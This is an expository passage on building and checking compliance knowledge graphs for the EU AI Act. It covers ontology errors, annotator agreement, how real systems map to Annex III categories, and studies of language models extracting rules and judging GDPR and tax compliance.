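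Adding disjointness axioms, which extended EL permits, would let a reasoner catch some wrong links automatically. A richer logic may also be practical, since SNOMED International reports that in initial tests a reasoner called Konclude handled a version of SNOMED CT with `not` and `only` about as fast as existing reasoners handle EL. But disjointness axioms only expose contradictions, so they would not reveal a missing link, or the reversed encephalopathy link, because its two classes overlap.

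Human auditors have lacked a common vocabulary for the errors they find. Lee and colleagues collected 251 usable terms for errors in SNOMED CT from 70 studies, and often several terms described the same fault. Their framework sorts errors by the component affected (a concept, a description, a subclass link or an attribute) and by eight quality factors, such as clarity, correctness and completeness. It also separates errors of omission, such as the missing knee link, from errors of commission, such as the thought-content link. Someone has to add what is missing in the first case and remove or change what is wrong in the second.

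In a trial of the framework, one author examined 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition and found possible problems in 38. One concept was for a scan of four body regions with a contrast agent, but its definition mentioned the agent for only one region. The most common problem, in 28 concepts, was a wrong definition status: the concept was fully described but not marked as fully defined. The same kind of mistake hid the ear operation, because a reasoner infers narrower concepts only for concepts marked as fully defined.

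Auditors do not yet classify problems consistently with the framework. When its three authors separately classified ten of the problems, they agreed on six at first. For the problem of a wrong definition status, they proposed three different factors before settling on a breach of editorial rules. They have not tested the framework in a large project or with other users.

Quality control takes mostly expert time, since a modern reasoner can classify all of SNOMED CT in seconds. If a physician needed ten minutes for each of the 3,228 candidate links mentioned above, the review would take 538 hours, or more than 13 working weeks. A second reviewer would double the hours. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT Editorial Guide* says corrections to older content will happen "as time and resources permit". Of the 67 wrong links the physician confirmed in the March 2022 release, 19 were gone by September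 2023.

More frequent releases correct errors sooner but leave less time for checking. *TOPIC 1: Frequency of Releases*, a set of SNOMED International working-group notes on monthly publication, accepts that some errors will inevitably appear in published editions before the next month's release fixes them. In that month, a compliance program using the faulty edition of an ontology could wrongly classify a provider's product as outside Annex III.

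An AI vocabulary is still small enough to review completely. VAIR has 118 purposes and Annex III has 25 categories, which makes 2,950 pairs. At a minute each, one person could check them all in about 49 hours and recheck only the affected pairs after a change. The maintainers could also keep a set of example products that lawyers have already assigned to legal categories, including at least one for every purpose that Annex III covers, and run the reasoner on them before each release. If the reasoner stopped listing a phone detector from that set as an exam-monitoring system, the maintainers would know that a link was missing before any provider relied on the result.

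## Assigning real systems and incidents to categories

Test products can reveal a missing link in VAIR only if the lawyers labelled them correctly. The rest of a compliance program also depends on people choosing the right labels. Before a reasoner can classify Proctify, someone has to read about the product and pick exam monitoring from VAIR's 118 purposes. If competent people often pick different terms for the same product, the result depends on who filled in the record.

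### Measuring agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers separately decide whether each of 100 AI products matches a use in Annex III:

| | B: match | B: no match | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: match | 5 | 5 | 10 |
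| A: no match | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 products, which sounds good. But if each reviewer had picked ten products at random, they would have agreed on about 82. The probability that both pick a given product is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the probability that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

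κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The score is low here because at least one reviewer matched 15 products to Annex III, but both reviewers matched only five of those. If each reviewer had matched half the products and they had still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80.

In *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, two coders rated how well pairs of codes from two medical terminologies corresponded. They gave the same rating 89 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.49 because each coder gave the top rating to more than 85 percent of the pairs.

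Correcting for chance agreement matters much less when people choose from a very long list. Osborne, Neu and colleagues (2018) point out in *CUILESS2016* that two people are very unlikely to pick the same code by chance from more than 320,000. Simple percentage agreement is therefore adequate for most studies of medical coding, but not for a yes-or-no question such as whether a product is high-risk.

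### How often medical coders agree

Choosing a SNOMED CT code for a diagnosis is much like choosing a VAIR term for a product, and several studies have tested how consistently people choose SNOMED CT codes. For *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts* (2007), Andrews, Richesson and Krischer sent 319 question-and-answer pairs from 15 clinical studies to three professional coding companies. Osborne and colleagues report that all three companies chose the same core concept for only 33 percent of the items. The two most similar companies agreed on 44 percent. These figures ignore differences in any extra codes for details.

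Two different codes can mean the same thing, so the companies might have agreed more than the percentages suggest. Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts* by computing which of the differing codes were equivalent, but even allowing for these, the data weren't acceptably comparable.

*Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025) found better agreement on an easier task. Two rheumatologists independently coded 291 short lines from the diagnosis lists in hospital letters, following a written guideline. They chose exactly the same codes for 73 percent of the lines. They matched on 82 percent when each doctor used a single code, but on only 8 percent when a line needed several, as "anxiety and depression" does, because a single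 omission is enough to prevent an exact match.

Osborne and colleagues started with harder material, phrases from medical records that earlier annotators had been unable to code with a single concept. Two annotators coded 1,929 of these phrases, and their agreement depended on the measure:

| Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly the same codes | 52.4% |
| Same meaning, in the annotators' own judgement | 71.6% |
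| Average overlap between the chosen concepts and everything above them in the hierarchy | 78.2% |

The researchers expanded each annotator's set of concepts to include all their broader concepts, then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of concepts in both sets by the number in at least one. For example, if one annotator labelled Proctify with a new VAIR term for detecting phones during tests, and another chose its parent, detecting prohibited behaviour, which sits directly below "purpose", the first set would have three concepts and the second would have two of them, so the overlap would be 2/3.

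The overlap measure can give a low score to terms that mean nearly the same thing. When one annotator chose "erythema", the medical word for redness of the skin, and another chose "redness", their agreement scored only 0.22. For compliance, it is more serious when the measure gives a high score to terms that the law treats differently. Credit assessment and fraud detection might share almost all their broader concepts in a vocabulary, yet only credit assessment falls under point 5(b) of Annex III. A study of AI coders should therefore measure whether they reach the same legal conclusion as well as whether they choose the same terms.

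### What guidelines can and cannot fix

In *Qualitative analysis of manual annotations of clinical text with SNOMED CT* (2018), Miñarro-Giménez, Martínez-Costa and colleagues examined why annotators disagree. Two medically trained annotators coded 20 short texts, which the researchers divided into 231 phrases. Two coding experts then produced a reference version. Both annotators matched the reference on 50 phrases, only one did on 89, and neither did on 92.

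In 17 of those 92 cases, the annotators agreed with each other but not with the experts. They therefore agreed on 67 phrases in total and, by the experts' standard, were wrong on a quarter of them. Two reviewers of Proctify could likewise agree on most points and still have misread the law.

The researchers sorted the disagreements with the reference into five categories. One phrase could fall into several.

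| Cause | Count | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human error | 156 | Reading "MVT qd", a daily dose of three cancer drugs, as a multivitamin |
| Gap in the guidelines | 38 | Coding "blood pressure" as a finding or as something to observe |
| Problem in the ontology | 22 | Coding "former smoker" as one concept or as "smoker" plus "in the past" |
| Confusing synonyms | 22 | Finding "anxious cognitions" listed under "worried" and not under "anxiety" |
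| Unclear language | 9 | Not recognising that "the artery" means one named earlier in the sentence |

Better guidelines could remove the 38 problems in the second row, about 15 percent of the total. They could also reduce some of the ontology problems by telling annotators which branch of SNOMED CT to prefer when a term appears in two.

Guidelines would help less with the largest category, because many of those errors were typos, failed searches or breaches of rules the annotators already had. More training, a better search tool and software that checks the rules while people work might help. The counts are partly guesswork, since the researchers never asked the annotators why they had chosen a code. Logical reasoning could not resolve any of the disagreements, partly because many SNOMED CT concepts lack the definitions needed to show that two codings are equivalent.

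Proctify's listing gives facial behaviour analysis as one of the system's purposes, although this is a technical step towards detecting cheating. A guideline that defined a purpose as a result the deployer wants, and put technical steps under capability, would lead most annotators to the same entry. A guideline could not settle whether Proctify infers a student's intentions, because that depends on how a court reads an open-textured legal term.

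### Uber's identity check and VioGén

Reviewers might disagree about two of the real systems that Golpayegani and colleagues modelled. Uber's Real Time ID used facial recognition to check that only the registered driver was using an account. Drivers who failed two checks in a row lost their contract, driver licence and vehicle licence. VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing domestic violence, uses a victim's answers to a questionnaire to estimate the risk that the same perpetrator will attack again. Police use the result to decide whether the victim qualifies for protection.

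The table describes both systems with Golpayegani's five concepts and adds the headings in Annex III that a reviewer might consider.

| | Uber's Real Time ID | VioGén |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain | Employment | Law enforcement, perhaps public services |
| Purpose | Confirming a driver's identity | Assessing the risk of another assault |
| Capability | Facial recognition | Statistical prediction |
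| Deployer | Uber | Spanish police |
| AI subject | Driver | Victim of gender violence |
| Possible headings | 1(a), 4(b) | 6(a), 5(a) |

Point 1(a) covers remote biometric identification, which establishes who someone is by comparing them with a database, without their active involvement. Uber's facial recognition check only tests whether the driver is the person registered to the account. The European Commission's draft guidelines treat this as verification, and point 1(a) excludes systems whose sole purpose is verification. But Golpayegani's broader definition of 1(a) would include Uber's check if someone had recorded its capability as biometric identification.

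Golpayegani and colleagues put the system under point 4(b), which covers decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship. The draft guidelines support this classification in one respect, because they treat permanent suspension from a platform as equivalent to dismissal, even for self-employed workers. One example in the guidelines is a tutoring platform that automatically deactivates the accounts of tutors with low scores.

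Uber could reply that its software does not score anyone's work. The draft guidelines exclude monitoring systems that a company uses purely for safety or to protect its assets, and keeping impostors away from passengers is a safety measure. This argument is weak if a failed check also ends a contract, but it would be stronger if a failure only blocked the account for an hour while an employee investigated. A reviewer therefore needs to know what happens after a failed match, which a description of the face-matching software would not include.

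VioGén is easier to place because point 6(a) covers systems that police use to assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and the European Commission's draft calls domestic violence tools a "classic example". These tools profile people, so the exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply.

Golpayegani and colleagues suggest that VioGén may also fall under point 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance, if police protection counts as such assistance. The draft guidelines list healthcare, social security and social services but not police protection. The list is illustrative, so it is arguable that point 5(a) applies.

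The same paper's list of selected cases labels public services as point 4, the heading for employment, although the detailed description correctly gives 5(a). If the wrong number had been entered in a graph, a program would have accepted it.

VioGén is high-risk with or without the second heading, but recording that heading could still affect later queries. A regulator looking for AI that rations public services would miss VioGén if its record contained only 6(a). If the Commission removed one of the two uses from Annex III, a record with both would show that the other might still apply.

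Annotators must decide separately what went wrong in an incident involving these systems. Suppose VioGén gives a victim a low score, the police offer no protection, and the perpetrator attacks again. The questionnaire may have been ambiguous, or the victim may have answered it at a bad moment. Officers could raise the score, but they usually trusted it despite warning signs, according to an external audit that Golpayegani and colleagues cite. An annotator who had to choose one cause could reasonably pick the data, the model or the officers. AIRO allows several risk sources for one risk, so the annotator can record them all.

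### Systems without a single purpose

Most categories in Annex III depend on what the provider intends a system to do. This works for Proctify, which has a single purpose. A general-purpose assistant that can analyse videos, write reports and search personnel files is much harder to describe with a term from VAIR.

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and it qualifies as high-risk. A definition based on a recorded purpose cannot reproduce this rule, because the classification depends on a missing exclusion. Applying the rule requires a closed-world check, which treats any exclusion that is not recorded as absent.

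The record should also include the exclusions. Golpayegani and colleagues have a separate policy format, AIUP, for describing intended uses, precluded uses and conditions of use. A program could compare the precluded uses with Annex III and list the Annex III uses that the provider has not ruled out. Someone would still have to read the provider's advertising, because a disclaimer alone is not enough.

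Reviewers may also disagree about foreseeable uses. The Act distinguishes a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but the European Commission's draft also treats foreseeability as a reason to count a high-risk use as part of a general system's purpose. Suppose a teacher uploads a recording of an exam to an assistant and asks who cheated. Even if the software is identical, this is misuse if all the provider's materials clearly exclude exam monitoring, but probably an intended use if they advertise the assistant for any task in education.

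A customer can change the classification too. Under Article 25(1), an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose can take on the provider's obligations. If a university configured the assistant to monitor exams, the university could become the provider of a high-risk system. The graph should therefore have a separate node for that use, because attaching the exam-monitoring purpose to the assistant itself would put every other customer's use in the same category.

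AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal, are also difficult to categorise. The European Commission's draft extends its rule for components of a larger system to agents, and assesses their linked actions together. This works when the provider has specified the steps in advance. But an office agent asked to arrange job interviews might decide to rank the applicants to invite the best ones first. Ranking applicants looks like a recruitment use under point 4(a), although nobody entered that purpose.

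The provider has to classify the agent before selling it, but the ranking may first happen months later. Logs of the agent's actions could help find such cases and show the provider which uses it needs to exclude or accept. The logs would not change the legal category by themselves, because that depends on the agent's intended purpose.

### When the categories change

A correct label can become outdated even if the product stays the same. Golpayegani and colleagues revised AIRO and VAIR as the AI Act went through seven texts, and VAIR still contains purposes that the final Annex III dropped. They did not publish a version for each draft because they wanted one stable release that matched the final law. Anyone who labelled products with VAIR in 2022 would have to search the project's commit history to find out what the terms meant then.

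The categories may change again, because the Commission can add, amend or remove uses in Annex III, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

A classification therefore needs to include the versions it was based on:

```
ex:verdict_31  a  ex:ClassificationVerdict ;
    ex:system       ex:proctify_v1.0.2 ;
    ex:category     aiact:AnnexIII_3d ;
    ex:lawText      ex:aiact_amended_2026-07-27 ;
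    ex:guidance     ex:commission_draft_2026-05-19 ;
    ex:vocabulary   ex:vair_snapshot_2026-11 ;
    ex:appliesOn    "2027-12-02"^^xsd:date ;
    ex:decidedOn    "2026-11-20"^^xsd:date .
```

The two dates at the end have different uses. A program uses `appliesOn` to choose the right rules, so each rule must have a start date and, once replaced, an end date. An auditor needs `decidedOn` to work out what the reviewer could have known. If the Commission replaces its draft guidelines, a query can find the verdicts that need review.

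An amendment normally changes the law from a certain date, so earlier verdicts remain correct for the earlier period. A court ruling normally clarifies what the text meant all along, so it can show that a verdict was wrong from the start. In either case, the program should add a new verdict and keep the old one. If it overwrote the record, the company could no longer show what it had decided in 2026 or why.

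The record should also keep a system's category separate from the duties that currently apply to it. Under a transitional rule described in the European Commission's draft, systems already on the market before a cut-off date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. VioGén could therefore belong under 6(a) now but not have to meet the requirements for several years, unless its design changes significantly before then. To apply this rule, a program needs the date a system reached the market and the date of its last significant design change.

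### Multiple labels, open verdicts and human review

The obvious solution for VioGén is to allow several labels, which has few drawbacks if each label has its own reason and status. The record could list 6(a) as well supported and 5(a) as arguable. Del-Pinto and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers will rarely choose identical sets of labels, so a study should measure agreement on each label separately.

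Reviewers may also add every category that might apply, to be safe. To prevent this, the vocabulary's maintainers can require evidence for each part of a category. For example, point 6(a) has three parts under the draft guidelines: the system is for law enforcement, it assesses an individual as a possible victim, and the danger is a crime rather than an accident. VioGén meets all three. Uber's check fails the equivalent test for 1(a) because it verifies an identity rather than establishing one.

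Some cases should get the verdict "undetermined", with a reason, so that each goes to someone who can resolve it. If the reviewer does not know whether a failed Uber check ends the contract automatically, someone can ask the company. For VioGén, a lawyer or a court would have to decide whether police protection is essential public assistance, because more facts from Spain's interior ministry would not settle it. If VAIR has no suitable term, its maintainers need to add one.

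Excluding open verdicts from agreement figures can also make coding look more reliable than it is. When Del-Pinto and colleagues built a reference set from 130 lines of diagnoses, their panel set aside 27 that were not diagnoses or were too vague to code, such as "Allergy". That was reasonable for their purpose, but if a compliance team excluded its hardest fifth of products and reported agreement on the rest, the figure would be weak evidence of agreement on the products most likely to cause disputes. The team should report how many products it excluded.

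A provider could abuse the "undetermined" option by leaving difficult questions open indefinitely. But it has to classify the system before selling it, so the option can only be temporary. A cautious program would apply the high-risk checks until the question is settled, which would give the provider a reason to settle it. The European Commission's draft refers providers in doubt to its AI Act service desk and to market surveillance authorities.

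Human review can resolve many disagreements. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, two coders matched 187 concepts from a nursing terminology to a health classification. They initially agreed on 88 (47 percent). They then worked through the concepts in batches until they agreed on all of them, so the final 100 percent agreement does not show that their matches were correct.

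Del-Pinto and colleagues used a stronger procedure for their reference set. A panel of four clinicians discussed each line, and a physician from outside the hospital decided when they could not agree. But the panel included both original coders and could see the original codes, which may have influenced the other two members. A lawyer reviewing Proctify's label should reach a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's answer. The team should also keep both original answers, because it cannot measure agreement from the final label alone.

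Reviewing every product twice doubles the work, so a team may want to recheck only some of them. If it rechecks only the products that the first reviewer matched to Annex III, which have the most duties, it will miss any that the second reviewer would have matched but the first did not. In the example with 100 products, reviewer B would see the ten that reviewer A matched and dispute five of them, but would not see the five others that B would have matched. Those five are among the 90 products that A left unmatched, so a random sample of 18 of the 90 would contain one of them on average.

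## Building and querying the graph with language models

People wrote and checked almost every part of the compliance graph described so far: the vocabulary, the links to clauses, the rules and the label for each product. Language models can do much of this reading and drafting by extracting classes, links and rules from legal text. They can also answer questions about the law, using a graph as evidence. An extraction mistake does more lasting damage than a wrong answer, because a wrong link stays in the graph and affects every later query that uses it.

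### From a policy document to a cited answer

Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, built a pipeline that does both jobs. It reads the AI Act, the NIST risk framework and a list of ten security risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a software security foundation. Suppose a developer at Proctify's provider wants to know what these documents require of the training videos. The pipeline works like this:

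1. A language model reads each document through a sliding window of 6,000 characters and proposes places to split it, such as the end of an article. If a piece is longer than 4,000 characters, the model splits it again.
2. The model lists the things each piece mentions and gives each a type. It might record "bias in training data" as a risk and "examination of datasets" as a control.
3. In another pass, the model adds relations between these items, for example that a control mitigates a risk. Every item keeps a reference to the piece of text it came from.
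4. A program compares items from different documents and links those with similar meanings. It measures similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and links each item to at most three counterparts.
5. When the developer asks a simple question, the program retrieves the five items closest to it and the neighbours of the top three. For a harder question, the model searches the graph itself in up to seven steps.
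6. The model receives the retrieved items, the original passages behind them and two worked examples, and writes an answer that cites the relevant articles.

The developer can then compare the answer with the cited article. No reasoner or validator runs at any point, so the model alone still determines the answer.

Baldwin and Ghanavati built each graph with two sets of types. One set came from AIRO, which they cut to seven classes and six relations, merging hazards into risks and impacts into consequences. In Proctify's case, the shortage of dark-skinned faces and the resulting inaccuracy would both be risks, while the false alarm and the false accusation would both be consequences. A rule requiring a control on the source of every risk could not run on such a graph. The other set, the "open" schema, consisted of types the model invented as it read.

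### What the graphs added

Five models each built their own graphs and answered 42 questions five times, with each kind of graph and with none. One of the five, gpt-4.1-mini, also graded the answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and relevance, using reference answers that the researchers had written from the policy documents.

| Model | No graph | AIRO types | Invented types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
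| gpt-5-mini | 4.38 | 4.56 | 4.68 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 3.90 | 4.19 | 4.23 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 3.79 | 4.25 | 4.34 |
| nemotron:30b | 4.29 | 4.49 | 4.45 |
| granite4:micro | 3.29 | 3.56 | 3.48 |

Scores rose for every model, by 0.17 to 0.55 points (the rounded figures in the table give 0.16 for the smallest gain). The comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the graph, although Baldwin and Ghanavati write that it does. Each model received the question and the worked examples in both conditions, but it received passages from the policy documents only when it had a graph. An ordinary text search that supplied the same passages might have helped just as much.

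The gains fit that explanation. They were largest on questions about definitions and attributes, where a good answer repeats the policy's wording. A graph should be most useful for questions that require following several links, but only gpt-oss:20b improved by more than 0.2 points on those. Its step-by-step searches found an average of half an item per question, so the graph's structure probably did not cause the improvement.

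The invented types beat AIRO's for three models, by 0.04 to 0.12 points, and lost for the other two by 0.04 and 0.08. Each model built each graph only once, so chance could explain differences this small. The result is also weak evidence against formal ontologies, because the experiment used only a few of AIRO's classes and relations. It kept AIRO's logic only as instructions to the model about which types each relation could connect. The scores suggest that a short list of standard types helps a model answer questions about as much as invented types do.

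Only eight of the 42 questions tested compliance. In each, the model had to judge whether a piece of code complied with a policy clause. The grader gave the strongest model tested, gpt-5-mini, a perfect 5.0 on these questions even without a graph. It is a small model from 2025, much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may need even less help with a law as widely discussed as the AI Act.

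### Why "poisoning" did not match "bias"

One question was which requirements in all three documents apply to unbiased training data. With AIRO's types, the answer covered the AI Act and the NIST framework but omitted OWASP's entry on data poisoning (deliberate tampering with training data). The search missed the entry because "poisoning" and "bias" have little in common. With the invented types, gpt-5-mini and gpt-4.1-mini found evidence in all three documents by trying a wider range of searches.

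Lowering the similarity threshold might have linked the two terms, but it would also have linked many unrelated ones. It would also be wrong to record poisoning as corresponding to bias, because an attacker can poison a dataset without making it unfair to any group, and Proctify's videos are biased although nobody attacked them.

The full version of AIRO can express the actual connection by recording poisoning (a threat) and the shortage of dark-skinned faces (a hazard) as two sources of one risk, lower accuracy for darker skin. A query starting from this risk would find both sources, whatever their names. The shortened schema had merged hazards, threats and risks into one type, so it could not separate a risk from its sources. Even with the full schema, a person or a model would have to identify the connection and enter it.

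### Following exceptions through the GDPR

In *GraphCompliance*, Chung, Onizuka and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with plain text that Baldwin and Ghanavati's experiment lacks. Their system builds one graph of the law and another of the case. The law graph breaks the GDPR into rules, each with a subject, a constraint, a context and conditions, and links every rule to the provisions it refers to. The case graph records who did what and connects the words in the case description to legal terms. For example, it might link Proctify's provider to "controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data.

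Suppose the provider sends exam videos to a company outside the EU. The system retrieves the rules that seem most relevant, and a language model judges whether the provider has broken any of them. If it finds a breach, a program follows the references from that rule to other provisions. The model then decides whether any of those provisions contains an exception that applies, such as the students' explicit consent. This resembles the ranked rules for Article 6(3), but here a model decides when an exception defeats a rule.

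The researchers tested the system on 300 scenarios based on enforcement decisions and official guidance. They scored it with F1, which is high only when both precision and recall are high. The best model, GPT-5-thinking, scored 49.8 percent when given the text of the GDPR, 50.8 percent when a search supplied the most relevant passages, and 57.1 percent with the two graphs, about six points more than with search. With an older model, GPT-4.1, switching off the step that follows references lowered the score by 9.6 points.

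The graphs helped most with the chapter on transferring data abroad, whose rules work like a decision tree. Larger models without the graphs wrongly reported a breach of that chapter in 52 percent of the cases where there was none. With the graphs, the rate was 4 percent for that chapter but still 37 percent for the chapter on individuals' rights.

An F1 of 57.1 percent is too low for an automatic verdict. If precision and recall were equal, the system would miss 43 percent of the breaches, and 43 percent of the breaches it reported would be false. GPT-4.1's score with the graphs also varied from 53.4 to 59.9 percent when the researchers reworded their instructions without changing the meaning. That range is about as large as the improvement from using the graphs, although the lowest score was still higher than the best result from text search.

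A revised version of the paper replaces the language model with a trained classifier and tests it on different data. In one test, the classifier missed 44 statements that it should have matched to a disclosure rule. The system had already retrieved a relevant rule for 43 of them, so nearly all the misses came from deciding whether the rule applied, which is also where human annotators disagree.

### Legal rules at each stage of training

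Both of those systems examine a product or a description of events, whereas *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies legal rules while a language model is still in training. Legal experts built its graph by hand, so its results are not evidence about automatic extraction. The graph has four kinds of node: laws, risks, training stages and detection rules. Most of the laws and standards are Chinese, but they also include the GDPR and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

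A planning program based on a language model matches a legal requirement to risks in the graph, finds the training stage where each risk can arise, and assigns the detection rule to another program. For a rule on discrimination, one program reads each batch of training examples and rewrites biased ones or reduces their weight. Others examine the model itself with 36 sets of three sentences. In each set, two sentences make the same unfavourable association with different social groups, and the third mentions no group. The program that monitors the training objective calculates:

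R = L(neutral) − L(group)

L is the model's average loss per token, which is lower for sentences to which the model assigns a higher probability. If the neutral sentence has a loss of 3.1 and the sentence about a group has a loss of 2.8, R is 0.3. Any value above zero triggers an alert, because it means the model assigns the association a higher probability when the sentence names the group.

This gives a legal rule a precise test, but the researchers chose the test, and no statute on the list defines discrimination as a positive value of R. The graph does let an auditor trace an alert to the law behind it. If the planning program finds no matching risk or rule, it records an empty result and does not declare the training compliant.

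The measured benefits are small. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of biased question answering rose from 61.4 to 63.1 percent. On a test of preference for stereotyped sentences, where 50 is neutral, its score improved from 64.5 to 63.0, but a rival method did better, at 61.7. Training took about 56 percent longer. Zhang and colleagues tested only bias. The component tests they summarise compare detection methods, not training with and without the legal graph, so the gains might be just as large if engineers ran the same detectors without any link to the law.

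### How accurate generated rules are

A model can also write the rules. Tax forms are a convenient test because every line has a right answer. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) compared having models work out US tax returns directly with having them translate the forms and instructions into a program that did the calculation. The table shows the percentage of 2025 returns that were right on every line.

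| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | First program | Program after general debugging | Program after line-by-line repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |

Judging by the percentages, the researchers probably scored direct answers on 50 returns and programs on 40. This difference in sample size cannot explain GPT-6's improvement, because even if all 33 of its successes with web search fell within those 40 returns, it would have scored only 83 percent.

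For the Claude models, most of the benefit came from repair, in which the researchers ran each program on a separate set of returns with known values and the model rewrote code that gave wrong results. Proctify's provider has no comparable set of known correct answers for Article 9. A set of products already classified by lawyers would help with Annex III, but not with deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

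A program can also pass every test and still contain errors. The test returns used only about 73 percent of the branches in the tax program. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 lines from the program by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each was equivalent to a reference program. They succeeded for 43 and found a counterexample for each of the other seven. Six were due to mistakes in the generated code, and the seventh to a mistake in the reference, which gave some widowed taxpayers a limit of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

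Legal provisions are harder than tax forms because the right answer may be in dispute. In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models turn each of ten EU provisions into a tree of conditions. A language model matched the conditions in different trees, and a solver then searched for cases where two trees gave opposite verdicts. Of the 304 pairs similar enough to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. Pairs that shared more structure were slightly less likely to agree.

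One case concerned Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain systems that infer a person's race from biometric data. In the example, a company sells police a system that infers race from faces. The article has an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired biometric datasets and law enforcement. Four models read law enforcement as an exception of its own, so their rules allowed the system. The other four also required lawfully acquired data, so their rules banned it. Legal commentators disagree about the same clause, so a better model might not settle what it means.

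In another case, one model mistakenly treated two alternative conditions in the law on unfair contracts as if both were necessary. The comparison exposed the difference, but a lawyer had to recognise which version was wrong. If all nine models had made the same mistake, the solver would have found no difference. The models also had only the text of each provision, without the guidelines or related articles that a lawyer would consult.

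*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a check that needs only one set of rules. A model translates a statute into logic, translates the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A program then tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. The method can catch a careless translation, but if the model mistranslates "or" as "and" in the first step, both logical versions could contain the error. The experiments used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas.

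There is less evidence on generating SHACL shapes. *NL2SHACL-Bench* (August 2026) was the first benchmark to pair written constraints with correct shapes. In *Automated Validation of Textual Constraints Against AutomationML via LLMs and SHACL* (2025), an expert had to make small corrections to generated shapes for engineering data, mostly because the written rules were imprecise. One rule, for example, was written as if a link from A to B also ran from B to A, which was not true of the data.

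A shape can also fail because the model invents a name for a relation. If the model wrote `hasSafeguard` where Proctify's record uses `hasRiskControl`, a rule requiring at least one safeguard would report a violation no matter how many controls the provider had recorded. *PolicyKG* (2026), a pipeline that turns institutional policies into shapes, avoids this by making the model choose from a fixed list of names.

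Errors that produce a plausible result are harder to notice. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a model from January 2024 translated four rules into code, and the human reviewer accepted three wrong translations. One was meant to measure the distance to a satellite but ignored altitude, so it gave a distance of zero for an object 400 kilometres directly overhead. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer who only checks that the code runs will still miss them.

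### Whether ontologies are still needed

The case against ontologies is that a capable model can read the law and the product file directly, so nobody has to maintain VAIR, choose one of its 118 purposes for Proctify, or update the links when the Act changes. A model can also read sales material and instructions, which a reasoner cannot use until someone turns them into triples. Two models did slightly better with AIRO's types and three did slightly worse, so a company has little reason to adopt AIRO just to answer questions.

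The case for formal rules is strongest when someone has to repeat or challenge a verdict. A validator gives the same result each time it runs the same shape on the same record. When Chung and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 without the graphs, its F1 ranged from 32.3 to 45.5 percent depending on how they worded the instructions. Later models may be steadier, but a provider that replaces its model still has to find out which verdicts have changed. An auditor cannot run a model's explanation of its verdict on another record, however persuasive it is. With a shape, the auditor can see that the limit is two percentage points, ask who approved it, and run the same limit on a competitor's product.

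The tax results support writing rules as code, since GPT-6 was far more accurate when it wrote a program than when it answered directly. They don't support ontologies in particular, because the program was in Lean, a language for code and proofs, and had no class hierarchy like AIRO's. A company that checks only its own product could keep its rules in ordinary code and choose its own names.

A shared vocabulary matters more when records come from many companies. In Baldwin and Ghanavati's experiment, gpt-5-mini created 21 types for the three policy documents and nemotron:30b created 47, many of which it used only once. If two providers described their products with types created this way, a regulator would have to match the names before running one rule on both records. A strong model might do this, but someone would have to check its work. The researchers acknowledge that their scores do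 not measure this benefit of a shared vocabulary.

The most sensible arrangement is for models to draft the triples and rules, people to approve them, and a program to apply them. Sharma and Kunkel's compiler already handles the last step for obligations that compliance staff have reviewed. Models can also search for missing links, such as the one between poisoning and bias, and for clauses with conflicting readings. Reviewers are still needed, but they can spend more of their time on disputed cases and less on typing.

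Models can even prove that a program meets its specification. Han and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to construct the 43 proofs of equivalence, with the reference program as the specification. Such a proof doesn't show that the specification is correct, and the reference program contained a mistake, which the researchers could correct by reading the official tax instructions. Before writing a specification for the ban on inferring race, someone would have to choose a reading of the exception. Each group of four models could supply a valid proof that its code matched its reading, and the company selling the system to police would still not know whether the sale was legal.
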